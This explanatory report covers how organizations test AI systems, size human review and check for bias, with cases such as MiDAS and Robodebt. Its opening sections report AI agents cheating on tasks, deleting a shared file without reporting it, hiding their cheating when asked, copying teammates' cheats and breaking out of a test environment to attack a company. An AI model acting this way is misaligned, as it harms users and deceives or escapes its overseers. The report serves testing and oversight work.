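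In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tested agents running on 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

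Differences this large matter to a buyer, and the provider's name is a poor guide to them, since Google's models appear near both ends of the range. Rates also differ between versions of a model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. Small differences are less informative, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its scenarios are not a sample of any hospital's work, so the rates are more useful for deciding which models to try first than for predicting how often an agent will cheat there.

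Users report a wider range of problems. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labeled 43 percent of them as overeagerness, the most common label, 17 percent as destructive actions and 6 percent as reward hacking, and a complaint could have more than one label. About one in five described significant or severe harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and people are more likely to report visible damage, such as a deleted folder, than cheating, which they may not notice. The collection also has no category for invented facts, so it can't show whether they are more or less common than these problems. Still, the complaints suggest that a test of an agent should cover what it changes as well as what it writes.

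Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that all of them attempted to cheat. They did not reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it, according to CyberScoop. Testers should instead check whether the changes to the hospital's records during the run match what the task required. They can also include a task that the agent can't complete honestly, such as reconciling two accounts when an invoice is missing. The agent passes if it reports the missing invoice and fails if it makes the totals match.

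NIST warns people who evaluate AI models to consider loopholes in their own test tasks, and how they describe the passing standard can create one. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), researchers told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 percent cheated in the first round. An organization should therefore hide some of its checks from the agent.

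An agent may also pass a test alone but cheat when it works in a group. Vaid found that agents that rarely cheated on their own usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When that cheat was labeled "accepted", 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated too. If a company plans to run ten agents that share their work, testing one of them won't be enough.

Agents need a test environment where they can do no damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, as Faisal recounts. An ordinary office agent is much less likely to do anything like that, but it should still be tested on copied records, without passwords to the real ones.

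Tests that miss such failures may be one reason that, in VentureBeat's August survey, most companies that test before launch had seen a system pass and then fail in front of customers. VentureBeat did not ask what kinds of failures these were.

### Reporting accuracy together with the review it required

Two systems with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. If a system's confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong, those cases can be sent to a person, but if its confidence is the same on every case, staff can't use it to choose which outputs to check. READY, a framework that Chatrath and colleagues developed at the AI data company Scale AI, measures how much review a system needs to reach a chosen target.

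In their case study, each agent stated how confident it was in its verdict on each audit question. Verdicts above a confidence cutoff took effect without review, and a clinician was supposed to decide the rest. The share of cases that end up right, which the researchers call reliability, is then

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h,$$

where $c$ is the share of verdicts that take effect without review, $a$ is the share of those that are right, and $h$ is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. The researchers did not have clinicians review the cases. They assumed that $h$ was 90 percent.

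They used half of the 750 cases to choose the lowest cutoff that seemed good enough for each system, then tested that cutoff, unchanged, on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence range was above the 76 percent target. The table shows four of the 16 systems.

| System | Accuracy alone, first half | Cases sent to a person, second half | Cases that end up right | Qualified? |
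|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were similarly accurate, but Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its errors. By the formula, about 84 percent of the verdicts that Sonnet 5 did not send to a clinician were right, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 would also send 96 more of every 1,000 audits to a clinician, adding 16 hours of work if each takes ten minutes.

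GLM-5.2 was among the most accurate systems and needed the least review, but its result was too close to the target to rule out luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and none of the possible cutoffs met the target, so reaching it required reviewing everything.

The exact review percentages should be read with some caution. Systems state their confidence in steps, so a cutoff can overshoot the target and lead to more review than necessary. Two of the other systems had the same accuracy, but the one with the more informative confidence needed review on 62 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the other. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets. They also found that, across all the targets they tried, only 46 percent of cutoffs chosen to just meet the target still met it on new cases, compared with 95 percent when they aimed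 five points higher. An organization that sets its own cutoff on past cases should expect similar failures unless it leaves a margin.

An accuracy target of 76 percent is too low for many kinds of work. To reach 85 percent in this study, every system would have had to send more than 90 percent of cases to a person. Human review could not have raised accuracy above 90 percent, because the researchers assumed that clinicians were right only 90 percent of the time. Newer models may need less review, but the quality of the reviewers would still matter.

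READY also reports how accurate the reviewing clinicians have to be. With Sonnet 5, the target of 76 percent would still be safe if clinicians were right in only 68 percent of the cases they received. The required accuracy rises to 81 percent with GPT-5.4 and 89 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna. A hospital can compare these figures with its own clinicians' accuracy on a sample of the cases they would receive, which are likely to be harder than average.

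If the hospital changes its target or its estimate of the reviewers, it can recalculate the result from the saved answers. If the provider changes the model, staff have to run the cases again.

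## Testing the belief that a system is neutral

A system can do well on an organization's own cases and still treat one group of people much worse than another, because overall accuracy averages over everyone. Buyers who call a system neutral may mean that a machine has no prejudice, that it errs equally often for every group, or that it takes no political side. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false, and each needs different evidence.

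### How a system without prejudice can discriminate

A model that scores benefit claims can give some claimants a higher risk score because of their nationality, even though it has no feelings about them. This happened in the Netherlands, where the tax authorities used a learning algorithm with nationality as one of its inputs to flag childcare benefit claims that looked risky. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports that officials checked the flagged claims by hand and wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

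The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. Human review reinforced the algorithm's bias rather than correcting it.

Removing nationality from the inputs might not have been enough. If people of one background tend to live in the same areas, a model can pick up much of the same pattern from postcodes. An organization therefore can't tell from a list of inputs whether a system errs equally often for every group, and has to count each group's errors to find out.

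### What 95 percent accuracy can hide

Suppose a city uses a system to flag benefit applications for a fraud investigation. These numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest applications | 7,600 | 1,900 | 9,500 |
| Honest applications wrongly flagged | 228 (3%) | 171 (9%) | 399 (4%) |
| Fraudulent applications | 400 | 100 | 500 |
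| Fraudulent applications missed | 80 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Accuracy | 96% | 90% | 95% |

The system is 95 percent accurate and catches fraud equally well in groups A and B. But an honest applicant from group B is three times as likely to face an investigation as one from group A.

A test on a random sample could easily miss this difference in error rates. A sample of 300 applications would include about 228 honest ones from group A and 57 from group B. The system would wrongly flag about 7 of those from group A and 5 from group B, and a tester who looked only at those counts might think group A had the bigger problem. If the city instead checks 300 honest applications from each group, it should find about 9 wrong flags in group A and 27 in group B. The 95 percent confidence ranges for the error rates are then roughly 2 to 6 percent and 6 to 13 percent, so the difference is unlikely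 to be due to chance.

"Errs equally often" can also mean several things, and they conflict when fraud is more common in one group. Suppose the system catches 80 percent of fraud and wrongly flags 3 percent of honest applicants in both groups, but 5 percent of group A's applications are fraudulent and 10 percent of group B's. Then 58 percent of the flags in group A are correct, compared with 75 percent in group B. An imperfect system can't equalize all three rates, so the city has to decide before the test which errors matter most, and for a fraud flag those are probably wrongful accusations.

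### What officials believe, and whether it makes them check less

Supporters of algorithms in government have often promised neutrality. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recount that supporters in the US presented predictive policing as a race-neutral answer to discriminatory policing. Critics worry that officials rely too much on algorithms because the algorithms seem objective, which some call "math washing".

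There is little direct evidence of how many officials believe their systems are neutral. Johnson and colleagues found that some cities had asked providers for accuracy figures by demographic group, so some officials don't take neutrality for granted. US hospitals test their predictive models for bias less often than for accuracy, which would fit a belief that the models are neutral. But a bias test also requires more cases and reliable records of who belongs to which group, and this added difficulty could explain the difference.

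The claim that organizations check a system less when they believe it is neutral is an inference. An organization that assumes error rates are the same for every group has no reason to break its results down by group, and if the assumption is wrong, the overall average won't show it.

Officials may also follow a system to protect themselves from blame, whether or not they think it is neutral. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) cites a study of bail decisions in Kentucky. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 percent more likely. The study's suggested explanation is that judges expect to receive less of the blame if something goes wrong after they follow the recommendation.

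Ozer and colleagues tested whether the public would blame a judge less for following an algorithm. People in two US samples read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. They blamed the judge slightly more when an algorithm had recommended probation, although this effect did not appear in a third sample. Officials who follow an algorithm to avoid blame may therefore get less protection than they expect, at least in similar cases. Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats’ Preferences for the use of AI*, are studying whether German and Swiss municipal officials see AI as a way to avoid blame. They were still collecting answers when they announced the study.

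### Three Dutch experiments on following a score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments to test whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, and whether they follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants played members of a school board, a role that ordinary citizens can hold in the Netherlands, and had to decide which of three new teachers to let go.

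Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 percent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so anyone who let that teacher go had followed the score despite conflicting evidence.

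In the second and third experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, a group that often faces negative stereotypes. The researchers included only participants of Dutch descent when comparing the names.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
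| Date | February 2020 | March 2020 | February 2021 |
| Followed the score when it came from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the score when it came from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Followed the score when the teacher had a Dutch name | not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Followed the score when the teacher had a Moroccan name | not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

Most participants overrode the score. Citizens treated the algorithm and the consultants about the same, and civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong.

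However, their test would have shown automation bias only if people had followed the algorithm more than they followed the consultants. About one citizen in nine did follow the algorithm against the written evaluation. Overriding the algorithm wasn't clearly good judgment, given its stated accuracy of 95 percent. Each participant also made just one decision with an unfamiliar system, and the researchers think people might defer more after repeated good experience.

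The stereotype result in the second experiment is suggestive but not strong. Participants were more likely to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. This was statistically significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.04), but not in the more common two-sided test (p = 0.08). The difference shrank and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded participants who had not read the task properly.

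Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had also expected an algorithm's neutral appearance to make people more willing to act on a stereotype, but they found no evidence of this. When the score came from the algorithm, 10.6 percent of people followed it for the Dutch name and 11.6 percent for the Moroccan name. When it came from the consultants, 6.2 percent followed it for the Dutch name and 12.9 percent for the Moroccan name. The difference between those two gaps could be due to chance.

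The name had the opposite effect on civil servants, who were less likely to let the teacher with the Moroccan name go. They answered within weeks of the government's resignation, and a third of them mentioned the childcare benefits scandal when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. Or they may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially because the panel that invited them had links to the government. The researchers had no results from civil servants before the scandal, so they can't separate these explanations. They also don't know how long any effect of the scandal lasted.

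### When hiring advice is biased

The lowest-scoring teacher in the Dutch experiments got a 4 with either name, so the scores were not biased. The experiments therefore don't show whether a reviewer would notice a hiring tool that marks down one group.

Bias in a hiring tool would be difficult to notice from individual files. Suppose the tool takes one point off every applicant from group B. A recruiter who compares a 6 with a 7 sees an ordinary difference between two people. The pattern appears only when someone compares the scores of many similar applicants, or gives the tool the same application twice with only the name changed. Changing the name will not reveal every bias, since the tool might also penalize a college or a career break that is more common in one group.

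Reviewers can also make biased decisions from unbiased scores. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a study of Kentucky courts in which judges were more likely to override low risk scores for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. An organization should therefore test the final decisions for bias as well as the tool's scores.

How fair a hiring tool seems can depend on what people were thinking about just before they judged it. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey that asked 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters in public-sector hiring. Half rated AI first, and half rated recruiters first. People who had first thought about human bias saw AI more favorably, and people who had first thought about AI became more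 critical of recruiters. The university's summary doesn't give the size of either shift.

The order of the questions changed people's views, even though they learned nothing about a particular system. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warns that people who want to promote AI may dwell on human failings instead of showing that their system is fair. The survey covered the general public rather than managers, but a sales presentation that begins by describing biased recruiters could have the same effect on a buyer. A hiring manager can guard against this by asking for the tool's error rates by group before the presentation.

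### How US federal purchasing rules define neutrality

President Trump's July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" limits federal agencies to buying language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) among the agendas it is meant to keep out, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025).

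*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), tells agencies how to apply the order. Under this guidance, a truth-seeking model gives factual answers and acknowledges uncertainty. A neutral model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its responses in favor of "ideological dogmas". Its developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

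This definition mainly covers political neutrality. A model could satisfy it and still make more errors on one group's applications than on another's. The definition also depends partly on what developers intended, which is hard to establish from a model's answers because training data can make a model lean to one side without anyone planning it.

Two agencies have since written their own clauses. The Department of Energy included one for its contractors in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, published drafts in March and June 2026 and a final version that took effect in October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final wording.

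| Rule | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memo, December 2025 | A nonpartisan model that does not favor "ideological dogmas" | Documents and a feedback channel; bias test results only if the agency asks |
| Department of Energy clause, May 2026 | No systematic favoring of a party, ideology or viewpoint by default | The contractor's own tests for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, with summaries on request |
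| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | Documents on request, and automated tests that the government may run itself |

The OMB memo sets a low minimum for what an agency must request: an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs, which can be a general inbox. A provider could supply all of these without any test of political bias. OMB points out that agencies often buy through resellers, who may have little information about how the developer built the model. An agency can ask for more if its planned use requires it.

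The Department of Energy asks for more measurement. Where feasible, its contractors must use "prompt pairs", two requests that differ only in the political side they take. A tester might ask a model for one speech supporting a tax cut and another opposing it, then compare how often the model refuses and how many caveats it adds. The clause also requires contractors to document known failure modes and recheck the system every year. It is the only one of the three rules that requires tests for demographic bias, but it doesn't specify how large a difference counts as bias.

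According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the March draft of the clause gave DEI as an example of forbidden dogma. The June draft dropped the example but would have required contractors to "ensure" neutrality instead of making "commercial efforts" toward it. The final clause removes most of the language on neutrality. The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

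### Arguments for and against the federal definition

A public agency serves people of every party, so a chatbot that favored one would lend the government's authority to that party's views. The definition still allows political work, since a user can request a one-sided speech. Even critics of the rules support testing. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

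McSherry objects that nobody knows what "ideological content" means, so officials could apply the label to whatever they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final GSA clause leaves a little room to pressure providers politically, but much less than the drafts did. The March draft makes this concern more credible because its example of dogma came from one side of a current political dispute.

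Other critics say contractors can't deliver what the definition requires. A coalition of companies that sell to the government argued that contractors running someone else's model generally cannot guarantee its neutrality (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Jessica Tillipman, who heads government procurement law studies at George Washington University, said GSA's final changes reflect how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually.

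Truthfulness can also conflict with even treatment. If one party's claim about unemployment is right and the other party's is wrong, a truthful model has to agree with one of them. Prompt pairs work well for speeches and other requests that have no correct answer, but on factual questions they could penalize a model for being right. A tester can avoid this by checking factual answers against sources instead.

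These objections apply more strongly to the definition than to testing. An agency could publish its scoring rules, some sample prompts and the largest difference it will accept, while keeping the remaining prompts secret so that providers can't train for them. Providers would then know the standard, and officials would have less freedom to change it for a model they disliked. The federal rules don't bind cities, but cities could use the same method.

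### Whether the system is less biased than the people it replaces

Supporters of algorithms reply that the people who make these decisions now are biased too. There is good evidence for this, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite studies that found discrimination even among highly educated professionals. A system is also easier to test than a person. A city can run thousands of applications through it with the names changed, and one correction will improve every later decision, although a flaw that isn't corrected will affect them all.

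The city could measure whether the system is less biased than its caseworkers by randomly assigning applications to caseworkers working alone, to the system alone, or to caseworkers who see the system's flags. Separate investigators would then establish which applications were honest, without knowing who or what had assessed them. The invented results below show the share of honest applicants accused of fraud.

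| Who decides | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 5% | 10% |
| System alone | 3% | 9% |
| Caseworkers who see the system's flags | 3% | 13% |

The system alone wrongly accuses fewer people in both groups than the caseworkers do, but members of group B go from being twice as likely as members of group A to be wrongly accused to three times as likely. A city that wants to minimize the number of people harmed would choose the system, while one that cares most about equal treatment might not. If caseworkers review the system's flags, group B does worse than it did before the city bought the system, as the last row shows.

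The city can't simply use its old case files for this comparison. If investigators used to look harder at group B, they will have found more of its fraud, and the files will make group B look less honest than it is.

The comparison also requires many cases. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 10 and 13 percent, the city would need about 1,800 honest applications from group B under each arrangement. At 1,900 such applications a year, as in the earlier example, comparing all three arrangements would take almost three years. Several cities that use the same system could get an answer sooner by pooling their results.

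## Deciding how much human review to pay for

A city that has tested an AI system on its own cases knows roughly how often the system is wrong, but it still has to decide how many outputs people should check. That number depends on the error rate, the share of errors reviewers catch, the harm a missed error does, and the cost of a review. Most organizations have to guess at least two of these.

### When a review pays for itself

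Review is worth its cost when $p \cdot r \cdot L > c$, where $p$ is the error rate, $r$ is the share of errors that review catches, $L$ is the cost of an error that takes effect, and $c$ is the cost of a review. It breaks even at an error rate of $c/(rL)$.

Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases a month. A review costs \$6, a missed error costs \$400, and reviewers catch 70 percent of errors. The break-even error rate is then

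$$\frac{6}{0.7 \times 400} \approx 2.1\%.$$

An office that believes the error rate is 1 percent will skip review, because review would cost \$60,000 a month and prevent only \$28,000 of damage. If the true rate is 5 percent, the 500 errors cost the office \$200,000 a month. With review, it would pay \$60,000 for the reviewers and another \$60,000 for the 150 errors they miss, or \$120,000 in all. The mistaken belief therefore costs the office \$80,000 a month.

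| True error rate | Monthly cost without review | Monthly cost with review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | \$40,000 | \$72,000 |
| 2.1% | \$86,000 | \$86,000 |
| 5% | \$200,000 | \$120,000 |
| 10% | \$400,000 | \$180,000 |

The opposite mistake costs less in this example. An office that believes the error rate is 5 percent when it is 1 percent wastes \$32,000 a month on review. With expensive reviewers and minor errors, overestimating the rate could cost more than underestimating it.

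Finding out the true error rate costs little by comparison. If careful grading costs \$20 per output, the office can grade a random sample of 300 for \$6,000. It should find about 3 errors if the rate is 1 percent and about 15 if it is 5 percent. If it decides beforehand to start reviewing when it finds 8 or more errors, it will make the wrong choice less than 2 percent of the time at either rate.

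The share of errors that reviewers catch matters as much as the error rate, and offices probably measure it less often. If reviewers catch only 35 percent of errors, the break-even error rate doubles to 4.3 percent, and at a true error rate of 5 percent, review saves just \$10,000 a month. Reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when a system is usually right, because they get used to finding nothing.

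The rule also doesn't specify whose losses to count. When a wrong output hurts a customer who never complains, the organization may lose nothing. If it therefore sets $L$ at zero, the rule won't justify a review at any error rate.

### Reviewing everything, a sample or selected cases

An office can also review only some of its cases. The table continues the example with a true error rate of 5 percent. Each way of choosing which cases to review works only if a particular belief is correct.

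| What people review | Reviews a month | Monthly cost | Belief it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | \$200,000 | The error rate is below 2.1% |
| A random sample | 300 | \$197,600 | The error rate is low, and someone will act if the sample shows otherwise |
| High-stakes cases | 1,000 | \$97,500 | Staff know which errors are expensive and can recognize those cases in advance |
| Cases where the system is unsure | 2,000 | \$100,000 | The system is less confident when it is wrong |
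| Everything | 10,000 | \$120,000 | Reviewers still catch 70% of errors at that volume |

Reviewing a random 3 percent of cases prevents almost no damage. Every randomly chosen case has the same expected benefit from review, so if reviewing one saves more than it costs, reviewing all of them does too. If it doesn't, the only reason to review a sample is to find out whether the error rate has changed.

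The row for high-stakes cases assumes that a missed error costs \$3,100 in 1,000 cases and \$100 in the other 9,000, which still averages \$400. Reviewing a high-stakes case prevents about \$108 of damage, while reviewing a routine one prevents \$3.50 and costs \$6. The saving depends on sorting the cases correctly. If staff mistake 100 high-stakes cases for routine ones, the monthly cost rises by about \$10,000.

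The row for unsure cases assumes that every missed error costs \$400 and that the fifth of cases with the lowest confidence contains 80 percent of the errors. If the system's confidence has no relation to its errors, that fifth contains only 20 percent of them, and the monthly cost is \$184,000. The office would then pay \$64,000 more than if it reviewed everything, while believing it was saving money. A case may also come back without a confidence rating. This happened in eight of the 12,000 clinical-audit runs by Chatrath and colleagues, who sensibly put those cases first in line for human review.

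An office might combine these approaches by reviewing all high-stakes cases, all cases where the system's confidence is low, and a small random sample of the rest. Without that sample, reviewers would never see the system's high-confidence errors on cases that look routine.

For AI agents, the office also has to decide when people review the work. If a person checks only the finished work, the office can compare many review rules using one set of saved runs, because the rule doesn't affect what the agent did. Chatrath and colleagues point out that saved runs are no longer enough if a person approves or corrects steps along the way. An agent that is refused permission to delete a file will do something else next, so the office has to run the agent under each approval rule to learn the rule's results and cost.

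### How a better system can produce worse results

Under the break-even rule, a manager decides how much review to do, but in many jobs workers choose how long to spend checking each output. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models what happens when those workers misjudge the AI.

In the model, a worker has $C$ hours and wants to complete as many successful projects as possible. Each project takes $t_0$ hours to set up and $t$ hours to review. The AI succeeds on its own with probability $1 - e^{-\alpha s}$, where $s$ is the scale of the AI system and $\alpha$ measures how much scale helps on this kind of task. If the AI fails, the review fixes the project with probability $1 - e^{-t}$. The expected number of successful projects is

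$$R = \left(1 - e^{-\alpha s - t}\right)\frac{C}{t + t_0}.$$

Longer reviews make each project more likely to succeed but leave time for fewer projects. The best review time $t$ satisfies $t + t_0 + 1 = e^{\alpha s + t}$ and falls to zero once $\alpha s$ reaches $\ln(1 + t_0)$. A worker knows the AI system's size $s$ but has to guess $\alpha$, and plans review time using that guess.

The next table applies these formulas to a worker with 100 hours and a set-up time of one hour. A worker who overrates the AI believes $\alpha$ is twice its true value, and one who underrates it believes $\alpha$ is half its true value.

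| AI's success rate on its own | Successful projects, accurate belief | Successful projects, overrating | Successful projects, underrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 20% | 35.6 | 33.8 | 35.3 |
| 30% | 38.5 | 30.0 | 37.8 |
| 40% | 42.8 | 40.0 | 40.9 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 45.2 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 20 to 30 percent, a worker who overrates it completes fewer successful projects. The number falls from 33.8 to 30, which is lower than with no AI. The worker now believes the AI succeeds 51 percent of the time and stops reviewing its work, so the worker finishes more projects than before, but 70 percent of them fail. Once the AI's actual success rate reaches 50 percent, overrating it does no harm, because even a worker who judged it accurately would skip review.

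Underrating the AI slows the gains but never reverses them. The worker who underrates it completes almost as many successful projects as the worker who rates it accurately when the AI is weak, and about 10 percent fewer when the AI succeeds half the time.

Qi and Wang prove that results can get worse as the AI improves if the worker overrates it by more than a certain factor, which depends on the set-up time. In their model, the employer pays for each use of the AI. Because every extra project adds to that bill, the employer wants more review per project than the worker would choose, even if the worker's belief is accurate. Workers who slightly underrate the AI can therefore be more profitable than workers who judge it accurately, so correcting mild skepticism can lower profit. Correcting workers who overrate the AI always raises profit in the paper's numerical examples.

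This is a mathematical result, and Qi and Wang have not tested it on real workers. It assumes that workers set their own review time, that using the AI doesn't correct their belief about it, and that a failed project earns nothing but causes no further loss. In an office where each missed error costs \$400, overrating the AI would do more damage than it does in the model.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

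From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS followed fixed rules, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* that it was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". But its use shows what can happen when an agency removes human review.

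When an employer's wage records didn't match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. If they didn't answer within 10 or 14 days, MiDAS found them guilty of fraud by default. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the person had said the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could later seize tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, received a bill for \$34,475, including a \$28,380 penalty.

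The agency's consultant, CSG, had suggested that the system only recommend decisions and that an examiner review each one. But CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought such a finding was too harsh on claimants. That reluctance may have been preventing false accusations like those that followed.

After complaints about MiDAS, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. It reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

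| How the agency made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 reversals in total. A 93 percent figure for the computer-only findings also circulated, but it came from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).

Investigators may have prevented some false findings, but the table doesn't show how many, because the cases they received could have differed from the others to begin with. Almost half of the findings were wrong even when an investigator was involved. The court noted that staff who made fraud findings used the same decision rules as the computer. Reviewers who have to apply a faulty rule will repeat its errors, so paying for more of them would have achieved little.

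One of those errors was averaging wages. Suppose someone earns \$6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to \$500 a week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming. This practice accounted for 72 percent of the reversals in an interim count of cases with staff involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Across the whole review, most people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat, and MiDAS could not distinguish this from fraud.

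Most of the evidence about what officials believed comes from their testimony in the lawsuit. In a later opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounts that Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director from April 2014, said she was unaware of any "issues" with MiDAS and that "it did what we thought it was to do." Two managers had investigated a complaint that the system treated every overpayment as fraud and concluded that it did not. But one of them, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody had acted on his advice. Moffet-Massey switched off the automatic decisions in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often.

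This testimony suggests that the director was overconfident and that people below her had better information. But she and Geskey were defendants, so they had reason to describe their conduct favorably. Both eventually won on appeal because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the agency's procedures violated clearly established law (Sutton, 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

Saving money explains the staff cuts at least as well as confidence in MiDAS does. The agency laid off 432 people in 2012, a year before the system started. *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees* (Wyant, 2012) reported that federal unemployment funds had paid for the jobs and that the agency needed fewer extra staff as unemployment fell. The agency expected to save \$35 million a year. *Michigan agency defends handling of unemployment fraud* (Associated Press, 2013) reported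 that the agency's director at the time said it had been forced to make the cuts, which included 20 people who mainly attended fraud hearings. However, an article in the files of the Maryland General Assembly lists eliminating more than 400 workers among the goals of MiDAS. Both accounts could be true if the agency expected the new system to make up for cuts it had to make anyway.

The agency also had little financial reason to look for false accusations, because each one could bring in money at the accused person's expense. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later refunded \$20.8 million and agreed to a \$20 million settlement, and that it admitted no person had double-checked the computer's conclusions. The refunds and settlement together equal about 14 months of the savings expected from the 2012 layoffs. This comparison is rough because the layoffs covered many jobs besides fraud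 review, but it suggests that an agency counting only its own budget might have skipped review even if it had known the true error rate.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2015, the scheme now known as Robodebt took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. The government demanded money back unless people could prove otherwise.

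Before Robodebt, compliance officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand. Under Robodebt, the government aimed to raise as many debts in a week as it usually had in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. The Royal Commission's report, as quoted by Self-Employed Australia, described cutting human involvement as critical to the predicted savings. The Commission also called removing the human element "a key factor in the harm" Robodebt did, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The government wrongly recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people, or about 2,000 dollars each, according to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*.

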